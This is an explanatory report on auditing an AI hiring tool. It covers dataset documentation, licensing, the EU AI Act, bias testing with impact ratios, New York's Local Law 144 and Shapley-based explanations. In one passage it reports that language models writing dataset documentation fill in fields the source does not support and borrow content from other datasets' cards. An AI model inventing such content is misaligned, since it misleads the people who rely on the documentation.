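In an afternoon, someone with access to the files can count the records, compare the dates with the stated period, measure how many values are missing and look for duplicates. Duplicates matter here because people apply for several jobs with the same CV. If one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, the vendor tested the tool partly on CVs it was trained on, and the 87 per cent is probably too high. For data from public sources, a reader can also look up the licence at the original source, which is safer than relying on the copy's label.

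Readers mostly have to take the vendor's word on consent, annotators' pay and instructions, and what data the vendor excluded. But they can ask for evidence, such as the text of the privacy notice, the contract with a labelling firm, or the program that filtered out the 5,500 CVs. A vendor who can produce none of these may still be telling the truth, but readers should treat the entry as a recollection.

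The employer also has no access to the files, because they contain other people's CVs and the vendor's contracts forbid sharing them. It must therefore trust the vendor even for the number of records, unless the vendor lets someone inspect the files.

### How complete documentation is in practice

Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers that introduced mostly popular datasets. On average, the papers covered 64 per cent of the 30 Croissant fields. Nearly all gave a name, description and creator. In a test set of 88 papers whose records human annotators had checked, 85 discussed limitations, but only 38 described the dataset's annotators, 24 gave the period of collection, 22 stated a licence and 11 discussed missing data. These counts exclude anything that appears only on a dataset's web page, where creators often put the licence, and some fields do not apply to every dataset. The counts are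 still informative because later readers cannot reconstruct when the data was collected or who annotated it.

Dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, have similar gaps. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,481 of these cards and found that the technical fields were fairly complete, while those on privacy, law, ethics and limitations had little in them. Datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.38), even though their readers have more reason to ask who did the labelling. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) counted 24,065 Hugging Face datasets in March 2023 and found that only 30.9 per cent had a card with anything in it.

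Language models can now write these documents, which reduces the labour, but Arda and colleagues found that they tend to fill in a field even when the paper doesn't give the information. The system that Zhang and colleagues built fills gaps with material from the cards of similar datasets. Two AI judges preferred its dataset cards to human-written ones, but both groups of human evaluators preferred the human-written ones. Borrowing is plainly wrong for a field such as consent, since one company having asked its applicants is no evidence that another did. Gebru and colleagues had also warned against automating datasheets, because the creators would no longer have to think about the questions.

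Some research focuses on licences, because a wrong one can make a dataset unlawful to use. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets. Hosting sites gave no licence for over 70 per cent of them. Where Hugging Face did give one, 66 per cent of the licences analysed were in a different category of permitted use from the licence chosen by the dataset's author, and Hugging Face's was often more permissive.

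More recent audits suggest that the problem persists. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as users keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of these datasets, 96.5 per cent lacked the licence text and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and the notice. A missing file does not prove that the label is wrong, but it leaves a user with little evidence of permission if the owner objects.

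*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Where all three items had a licence, "share-alike" terms, which oblige users to pass on the same conditions, carried through to the application in 4.7 per cent of cases. One popular model for comparing texts, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled with a permissive licence, yet nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms. A vendor could easily use such a model to match CVs with job adverts and see only the permissive label. The study covers only models with declared training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face, and courts have not settled how far a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it.

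### A complete datasheet for the wrong data

These completeness scores measure how much of a form the creators filled in. Even if the vendor answered every question truthfully, the dataset would still be unsuitable for choosing lorry drivers, and given the label, it might be unsuitable for choosing office staff too. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity, which means that the data measure what their users think they measure.

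Averages can also hide an unsuitable part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a four-country collection with otherwise exemplary documentation. In the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The documentation describes the collection as a whole, so a developer in Nairobi could read all of it without learning that the labels most relevant to them are close to arbitrary. The equivalent in the CV data would be if managers at one of the six employers had chosen interviewees almost at random.

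The EU's AI Act does require suitable data, at least for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. Under Article 10, the data a provider uses for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also address the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps, and its own assumptions about what the data measure. The CV vendor would therefore have to defend its assumption that managers' choices indicate good candidates. Annex IV lists datasheets as part of the technical documentation, so the vendor's datasheet could serve as evidence, but filling it in does not fulfil Article 10.

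These duties apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. A 2026 European Union regulation postponed them, and the EU gave the late preparation of standards as one reason. The regulation also extends to deployers the narrow permission that providers already had to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias.

Article 10 gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for the quality and governance of datasets, EN 18284 (prEN 18284 in draft), which is meant to fill in such details. A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal cites it, so a vendor who advertises compliance with the draft gains no legal benefit from following it, though its advice may be sensible.

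### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This would matter to the employer if the vendor had built the CV tool on such a model, because the model would have been trained on other data before the 40,000 applications.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts:

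- general information about the provider, the model and the types and rough quantities of data
- the sources, including large public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data
- how the provider respected copyright holders' choices and removed illegal content

For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains. Providers do not have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources. The EU's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check the training data work by work. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

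The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries, and one similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

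Far more summaries exist now. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab has found none. The lab has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Small open projects did best. The Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

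Blankvoort and colleagues designed the grading method to judge the document, and a grader cannot see whether a provider left a source out. The method also counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a low grade does not by itself mean that the provider broke the law. A provider that uses only licensed data, as Bria AI reports doing, has much less to fill in and can score well with a short summary.

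### The case against saying more

Companies object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Two vendors can buy the same computers and use the same published methods, so how they select and clean data may account for most of the difference between their products. The Commission accepted part of this argument. Its template requires little detail about licensed data, and a provider need not name a private dataset bought from a third party unless its use is already public knowledge.

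Privacy is another objection. The applicants sent their CVs to get a job, and a detailed breakdown could expose them. If the vendor published its counts by employer, job, age and nationality, some groups would contain only one person.

Fear of legal claims is also a reason, though a less respectable one, to write a short datasheet. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its owner to legal risk, and Mahari and colleagues name copyright scrutiny among the reasons companies disclose less. Claims can be as large as the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay after a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. But authors need disclosure because they cannot enforce their rights against a use they never hear about, and the Commission gives enforcement of rights as a purpose of the summary.

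The trade-secret objection is much stronger for some entries than for others. An exact recipe of sources and proportions could help a competitor. But a competitor would probably gain little from learning that the label means "interviewed", that sex is missing for 29 per cent of applicants or that the vendor threw away 5,500 unreadable CVs, and these are the entries the employer most needs. Where an entry is a real secret, the vendor can write "withheld" instead of leaving a blank, so that the reader knows an answer exists. It can also merge small groups before publishing counts, and give buyers fuller details under a confidentiality agreement. If its contracts and data protection law allow it, the vendor could also invite an analyst whom the employer trusts to run the counts and search for duplicates on the vendor's own computers, and to take away only the totals and no CVs.

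## Testing for bias and reporting the result

Even with a complete datasheet for the vendor's 40,000 applications, the employer would not know how the CV tool treats men and women among its own 2,000 applicants. To find out, somebody has to compare the tool's results for the two groups. The arithmetic takes minutes, but the tester first has to make several decisions, any of which can change the result.

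### Choosing the groups, outcome, data and metric

Most testers compare applicants by sex and ethnicity, because employers often have that information and discrimination law covers both. The law in many countries also covers age and disability, but the vendor has no data on disability. Testers should also check combinations of groups, since a tool can have acceptable results for women overall and for Black applicants overall while rejecting Black women far more often. These combined groups contain fewer people, so their results are less certain.

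A bias test should measure an outcome that matters to the applicant, which for the CV tool is reaching an interview. The average score is a poor substitute, because a two-point difference affects who gets an interview only near the cut-off.

The best data come from the employer's own applicants, scored by the version of the system the employer uses and judged at the employer's actual cut-off. The consultancy used the vendor's archive, which is easier to get but covers other employers' applicants.

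The tester then picks a metric and writes down, before seeing any numbers, which results would lead to which action. Someone who chooses after seeing the numbers can often find a comparison on which the tool does well. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of published bias audits, mentions the term "discrimination-hacking" for this practice.

### Selection rates, and how much is chance

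Suppose the employer now interviews everyone above a cut-off score instead of the top 400. The tool advances 300 of 1,200 men and 152 of 800 women. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group that advances, is 25 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women. The impact ratio is 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76.

Some gap would appear by chance even if the tool treated both groups alike. A common check divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large:

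z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall selection rate, 452 ÷ 2,000 = 22.6 per cent. The gap is 6 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.9, so z is about 3.1. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 600 tests. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance about one time in 20.

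Suppose a smaller employer uses the tool, and it advances 30 of 120 men and 15 of 80 women. The impact ratio is almost the same, 0.75, but z is only about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly three tests out of ten. This employer has no good evidence of either a difference or equal treatment, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.30.

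For the larger employer, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.90. It excludes 1, so the tool very probably selects women less often, but it includes 0.8. A contract that requires "an impact ratio of at least 0.8" should therefore specify whether the requirement applies to the measured ratio or to the whole interval.

Small employers cannot easily solve this problem. With the same proportions of men and women, an employer would need about 1,600 applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between rates of 25 and 19 per cent. Testing many groups brings the opposite risk of finding a gap by chance. In 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, an unbiased tool would show at least one statistically significant gap 64 per cent of the time. Reports should give the counts behind every rate so that readers can do these calculations themselves.

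### Whether qualified people get through

Selection rates do not show whether the tool rejected people it should have advanced. Suppose we knew that 360 of the men and 240 of the women who applied could do the job, a larger group than the recruiters would choose to interview. The tool advances 252 of these men (70%) and 132 of these women (55%).

| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
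| Selection rate | Advanced ÷ all applicants | 300 ÷ 1,200 = 25% | 152 ÷ 800 = 19% |
| True positive rate | Qualified and advanced ÷ all qualified | 252 ÷ 360 = 70% | 132 ÷ 240 = 55% |
| Precision | Qualified and advanced ÷ all advanced | 252 ÷ 300 = 84% | 132 ÷ 152 = 87% |

The tool has a much lower true positive rate for women than for men, but slightly higher precision, because it is in effect stricter with women. It lets fewer unqualified women through, but it also rejects 45 per cent of qualified women, against 30 per cent of qualified men. The recruiters meet only the people who advanced, so they can judge the tool's precision but not its true positive rate. They could sincerely report that the women they interview are at least as good as the men and conclude that the tool is fair.

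One equation connects the three measures. For any group,

selection rate × precision = share of the group that is qualified × true positive rate

Both sides of the equation equal the share of the group that is qualified and advances, which is 21 per cent for men and 16.5 per cent for women. In this example 30 per cent of each group is qualified, so a better tool could make all three measures equal for men and women. If the qualified shares differ, the equation rules that out for any tool that advances some qualified people. Suppose 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women are qualified, and a perfect tool advances all of them and nobody else. Its true positive rate and precision are 100 per cent for both groups, but its impact ratio is 0.67.

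A vendor with a low impact ratio may therefore argue that fewer women in the pool were qualified. This can be true, but the vendor's only measure of who is qualified is the "interviewed" label in its datasheet. If managers overlooked qualified women, the true positive rate will make the tool look fairer than it is. Selection rates avoid this problem because nobody has to judge who was qualified, but they cannot distinguish a biased tool from a real difference among the applicants.

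The employer can estimate the true positive rate with the method from the impact assessment, in which recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores. In the example, 108 of the 648 rejected women (17 per cent) and 108 of the 900 rejected men (12 per cent) are qualified. If the recruiters read 150 CVs from each group, they would find about 25 qualified women and 18 qualified men. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, so they would have to read several times as many CVs.

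### The four-fifths rule, and what to do about a low ratio

The 0.8 figure comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

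The CV example shows why the 0.80 threshold is not enough on its own. If eight more women had advanced at the large employer, its ratio would have been exactly 0.80, but there would still have been strong evidence of a difference (z of about 2.6). At the small employer, one more woman would have brought the ratio up to 0.80, and the evidence of a difference was already weak. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

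Reaching 0.8 does not protect an employer from liability either. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by researchers at Cornell University, no jurisdiction treats a ratio above or below 0.8 as settling whether an employer discriminated. Federal enforcement has become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. His order did not change the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

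An employer that measures 0.76 should look for the cause before changing anything. It can compare the CVs of women just below the cut-off with those of men just above it, and ask the vendor which features account for the difference. If career breaks lower the score and have little to do with the job, the vendor can stop using them as a feature and retrain the tool. Lowering the cut-off for everyone often narrows the gap but means more interviews. In the United States, federal law forbids different cut-off scores by sex, so the employer can't lower it only for women. After any change, somebody should test the tool again on new applicants, because a fix designed around last year's 2,000 applicants will look better on them than on anyone else. If nothing works, the employer can stop using the tool.

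### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define as cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law would cover the CV tool at a New York office, because a low score ends an application. It would not apply if another employer counted the same score as one of several equal considerations.

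The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. They must also exercise impartial judgement. The city does not approve or list auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool. The consultancy hired by the CV vendor could therefore meet the conditions on employment and financial interest, even if the vendor had chosen the sample.

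The employer must publish a summary on its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown and, for each group, the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. The auditor must cover sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law does not cover age or disability.

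Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The Department confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although discrimination law still applies. An employer complies by publishing its ratio, even if it is 0.3, and breaks the law by withholding it, even if it is 0.95. The audit therefore only tests for bias, and the claim "Local Law 144 compliant" is about the employer's paperwork.

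The formula can also miss a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. For tools that produce scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested. Suppose 620 of the 1,200 men and 380 of the 800 women score above the CV tool's median. The published ratio would be 47.5% ÷ 51.7% = 0.92, although the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.76.

### What employers have published

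The Cornell-led team, which included Data & Society and Consumer Reports, had 155 students look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching the website of each of 391 employers, and the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about shops or warehouses.

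These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have put the audit where nobody could find it. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit was required. Of 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

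Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but indirect evidence suggests that employers publish selectively. They have a reason to withhold bad results, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios under 0.8 before the students began.

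Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A typical audit contains many ratios and counts even if only one is low, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex together, rather than by sex alone. These groups are smaller, so chance has more effect, and the 53 per cent is therefore not the share of tools that discriminate.

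The data behind the audits are a greater worry. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. Some of the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios contain no information about the tool. Most reports used real records, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer named in the report. Pooling helps with the small numbers described above, but it can also hide one employer's bad result among the others' good ones, especially if each employer sets its own cut-off.

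In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing. To see how much this could change the ratios, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had advanced either none or all of them. Suppose 200 more people had applied to the invented employer without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 152 ÷ 1,000 or as high as 352 ÷ 1,000, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.41. Under this assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers call the assumption unlikely, and when they instead distributed the unknown applicants in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Auditors can narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced. The city does not let them guess missing sex or ethnicity,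 for instance from names.

Auditors also see problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), writing from an auditing firm that built software for Local Law 144, say that the data requirements, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself need attention. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

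### How the city has enforced the law

The Department relies on complaints, which applicants can rarely make because they do not know what software an employer uses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the main findings. The Department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

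The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the staff made only 12 calls and that there were two real complaints over the two years. Twelve calls are too few to give a precise failure rate, but they show that a low number of complaints does not mean employers were complying.

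The Department accepted most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It has since become generally more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which requires research into how such tools affect employees.

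Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026. Its Human Rights Act also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer with a ratio of 0.3 cannot satisfy the law just by publishing that ratio.

### Sensitive data under the EU's Article 4a

The EU employer can count men and women without much legal difficulty. Recording ethnicity and disability is harder because the GDPR treats them as "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions. Without that data, nobody can calculate impact ratios for ethnic groups or disabled people.

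The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding Article 4a to deal with this. The permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias now covers deployers as well as providers, and includes AI systems and models that are not high-risk. It took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the rules for recruitment tools, to give companies time to prepare, so the employer could already use it.

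The employer may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The GDPR continues to apply.

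Two of these conditions could make testing difficult. One bars the employer from sending the data to other parties or giving them access, which seems to rule out sharing applicants' ethnicity with the vendor and could also obstruct an outside auditor. A consultancy that handles the data only on the employer's instructions may not count as an "other party", but the article does not define the term, so the employer should take legal advice or run the calculation itself and hand over only the totals. The other requires the employer to delete the data, so next year's test will need new data from new applicants, some of whom will decline to answer.

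The article gives deployers a permission and explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer that never asks about ethnicity has not broken it. Providers of high-risk systems, however, must examine their data for bias under Article 10.

### Testing language models with invented applicants

Testers can avoid sensitive data by using invented applicants. They take one CV, change only the name or another sign of identity, and see whether the tool's answer changes. Researchers have used this method widely on the large language models that vendors now build into recruitment software.

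An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points at a given cut-off. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. The gaps favoured women over men and Black over white applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer removed them.

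The two studies found similar results for women but different results for Black men. They used different models and instructions, so both may be right. A vendor's test of the model alone therefore gives a buyer little evidence of how the model behaves in the product, where it also receives the vendor's instructions and the employer's job advert. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may not be biased in the same direction.

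This method can also miss bias. If the CV tool marks down career breaks, it will give "John" and "Joan" the same score for the same CV, and the test will find no bias. Women will still advance less often if career breaks are more common among them. The employer therefore also needs the impact ratio for its real applicants.

### When a result stops being true

New York accepts an audit for one year after the auditor carries it out. This limit does not apply to the data, and the employer can choose what period the data covers as long as the summary explains the choice. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports that appeared to use records from the same period as the preceding 2023 reports. Most reports also had no version number, so readers could not tell whether the tool had changed between audits.

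A year between tests can be too long. The applicants change when the employer advertises somewhere new. If it recruits through a network for parents returning to work, for example, more of the women will have career breaks, and the ratio can fall even though the software hasn't changed. The cut-off rises when there are fewer vacancies, and the CV tool's ratio was 0.92 with the cut-off at the median but 0.76 with a higher one. The model changes when the vendor retrains it or switches to a newer language model, sometimes without telling customers. An employer should ask for a new test after any of these changes, and its contract should require the vendor to announce updates.

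Frequent model changes make the shortage of data worse. The small employer with 200 applicants a year would need eight years to collect 1,600 applications, and its vendor will have replaced the model several times by then. The employer can instead ask the vendor to run the old and new versions on the same stored applications, if data protection law allows, and count the people whose outcome changes. Even a few changed outcomes can matter. If ten of the large employer's 2,000 outcomes changed, all for women and in the same direction, the ratio would move from 0.76 to 0.71 or 0.81. The vendor should therefore report the changes separately for each group.

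## Reviewing whether a system's decisions can be explained

An impact ratio of 0.76 does not explain why the CV tool gave one particular applicant a low score. The folder's explainability review, written by the vendor's engineers, concludes that the tool is "explainable", which could mean any of three things:

- The builder can describe how the model works in general, including what data it uses and what tends to raise or lower a score.
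- The operator, in this case a recruiter, can say why one CV got the score it did.
- The affected person can understand the reason and contest the decision.

A system's decisions can be explainable in one sense but not in others. The engineers may know every step of the training but not why a certain CV scored 20. A recruiter may have a chart of the reasons but not know how to explain them in a letter. When a review does not specify which sense it uses, readers should assume that it covers only the builder's knowledge, especially if the builder wrote it.

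### Criteria for a review, and their current status

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four principles that work well as headings for a review. The definitions below come from that paper, and the questions about the CV tool are this report's additions.

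| Principle | Definition | Question for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Does every score come with reasons? |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Can a rejected applicant say what counted against them? |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | Did the stated reason really lower the score? |
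| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Does the tool refuse to score lorry drivers and CVs it cannot read? |

The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The tool may reject an excellent candidate and correctly report that a career gap lowered the score, or it may be right to reject someone but give a false reason. The 87 per cent accuracy figure in the vendor's model card therefore provides no evidence about the explanations.

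The report is a final NIST publication, but it is meant to guide future research and measurement, and it sets no thresholds. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a Technical Specification published in September 2025 (ISO, 2025), also sets no thresholds. According to the scope printed in BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, it describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, such as policymakers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. It can help a reviewer choose a method, but meeting it does not require a vendor to pass a test of whether its explanations are true.

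The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), focuses on the people affected by a decision. It wrote its main guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. According to Phillips and colleagues' summary, an explanation can cover the reasons for a decision, who was responsible, what data the system used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact. ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. According to a notice on ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

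The ICO also published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, covering significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft's main requirement is that organisations tell people enough to understand the decision and see what in their own case affected it. Repeating the privacy notice does not meet this requirement. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the draft also warns against overly technical explanations of algorithms.

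In May, the ICO closed its consultation on draft guidance on AI and automated decisions, but its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code will follow, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. A vendor who already claims to comply with this code is therefore referring to an unfinished document.

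None of these documents sets a pass mark, so an employer that wants one has to write it into the contract. For example, the contract could require that, in at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen rejections, correcting the stated main reason raises the score more than correcting any other listed reason.

### How Shapley attribution works

Many explainability reviews contain a chart showing how many points each feature of an application added to or subtracted from its score. The usual method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. SHAP, a widely used program, treats the features of an application as the players and the model's output as the winnings. It measures each feature's contribution by comparing the applicant's value with a reference value.

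Suppose an applicant has a three-year career gap and no degree, and the tool gives the CV 20 points. To explain the score, the vendor picks a reference applicant who differs only in these two features. Reference A has no gap and a master's degree, and scores 50. The vendor changes A's features to the applicant's, separately and together, and records each new score. Another possible reference, B, has a one-year gap and a bachelor's degree, and scores 40.

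| Application scored | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| The reference applicant | 50 | 40 |
| With the applicant's career gap (G) | 40 | 35 |
| With the applicant's lack of a degree (D) | 45 | 22 |
| With both | 20 | 20 |

The effect of the gap depends on when the vendor changes it. Starting from A, changing the gap first lowers the score from 50 to 40, a loss of 10. Changing it after the degree lowers the score from 45 to 20, a loss of 25. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

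G = ½ × [(40 − 50) + (20 − 45)] = −17.5

D = ½ × [(45 − 50) + (20 − 40)] = −12.5

The two values add up to −30, which is the drop from 50 to 20. The method is attractive because it accounts for the whole difference. With A as the comparison, the career gap is the main reason for the low score.

Against B, the same calculation gives a different main reason:

G = ½ × [(35 − 40) + (20 − 22)] = −3.5

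D = ½ × [(22 − 40) + (20 − 35)] = −16.5

Now the missing degree accounts for most of the difference, although the applicant and the model are the same. B also has a career gap, so the gap explains little of why this applicant scored lower than B. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different references, and readers cannot tell which comparison a chart shows unless it names its reference.

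Vendors often average over many reference applicants, but then the result depends on who is in the pool. With equal numbers of A and B, the values are −10.5 for the gap and −14.5 for the degree, so the degree is the main reason. With three of A for every B, they are −14 and −13.5, and the gap is the main reason again. A vendor could choose a pool that makes career gaps look less important, so the review should state the reference and the reason for choosing it. For a rejected applicant, people whom the employer interviewed for the same vacancy are a sensible choice.

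Real tools use more than two features. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample, which adds some random error.

A counterfactual explanation avoids the reference problem by describing a change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the cut-off is 38. The applicant would have passed with no career gap (45 points) or with a master's degree (40), but not with a bachelor's degree (35) or a one-year gap (22). Most applicants will find this easier to follow than "−17.5". However, several changes would often have been enough, and someone still has to choose which to report. "You would have passed without a career gap" is useless as advice because nobody can undo a gap, but it may be what the applicant needs for a complaint.

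### Four checks on an explanation

To test an explanation's fidelity, the reviewer changes the feature it names as most important and checks whether the output moves as predicted. But such changes can produce unrealistic applications, such as one from an 18-year-old with a master's degree, and the model may react to the oddity.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, tested methods that rate how important each pixel is to an image classifier. The researchers removed the pixels each method rated most important from photographs, retrained the classifier on what was left, and measured its accuracy. If a method had found the important pixels, accuracy should have fallen sharply. The classifier's normal accuracy was about 77 per cent, and it still reached about 64 per cent after the researchers had removed 90 per cent of the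 pixels at random. Several popular methods were no better than random selection at finding pixels that mattered. The study shows that widely used methods can fail a test their users had not thought to run, but it covers only images, so it does not show that a chart explaining a decision about a CV is wrong.

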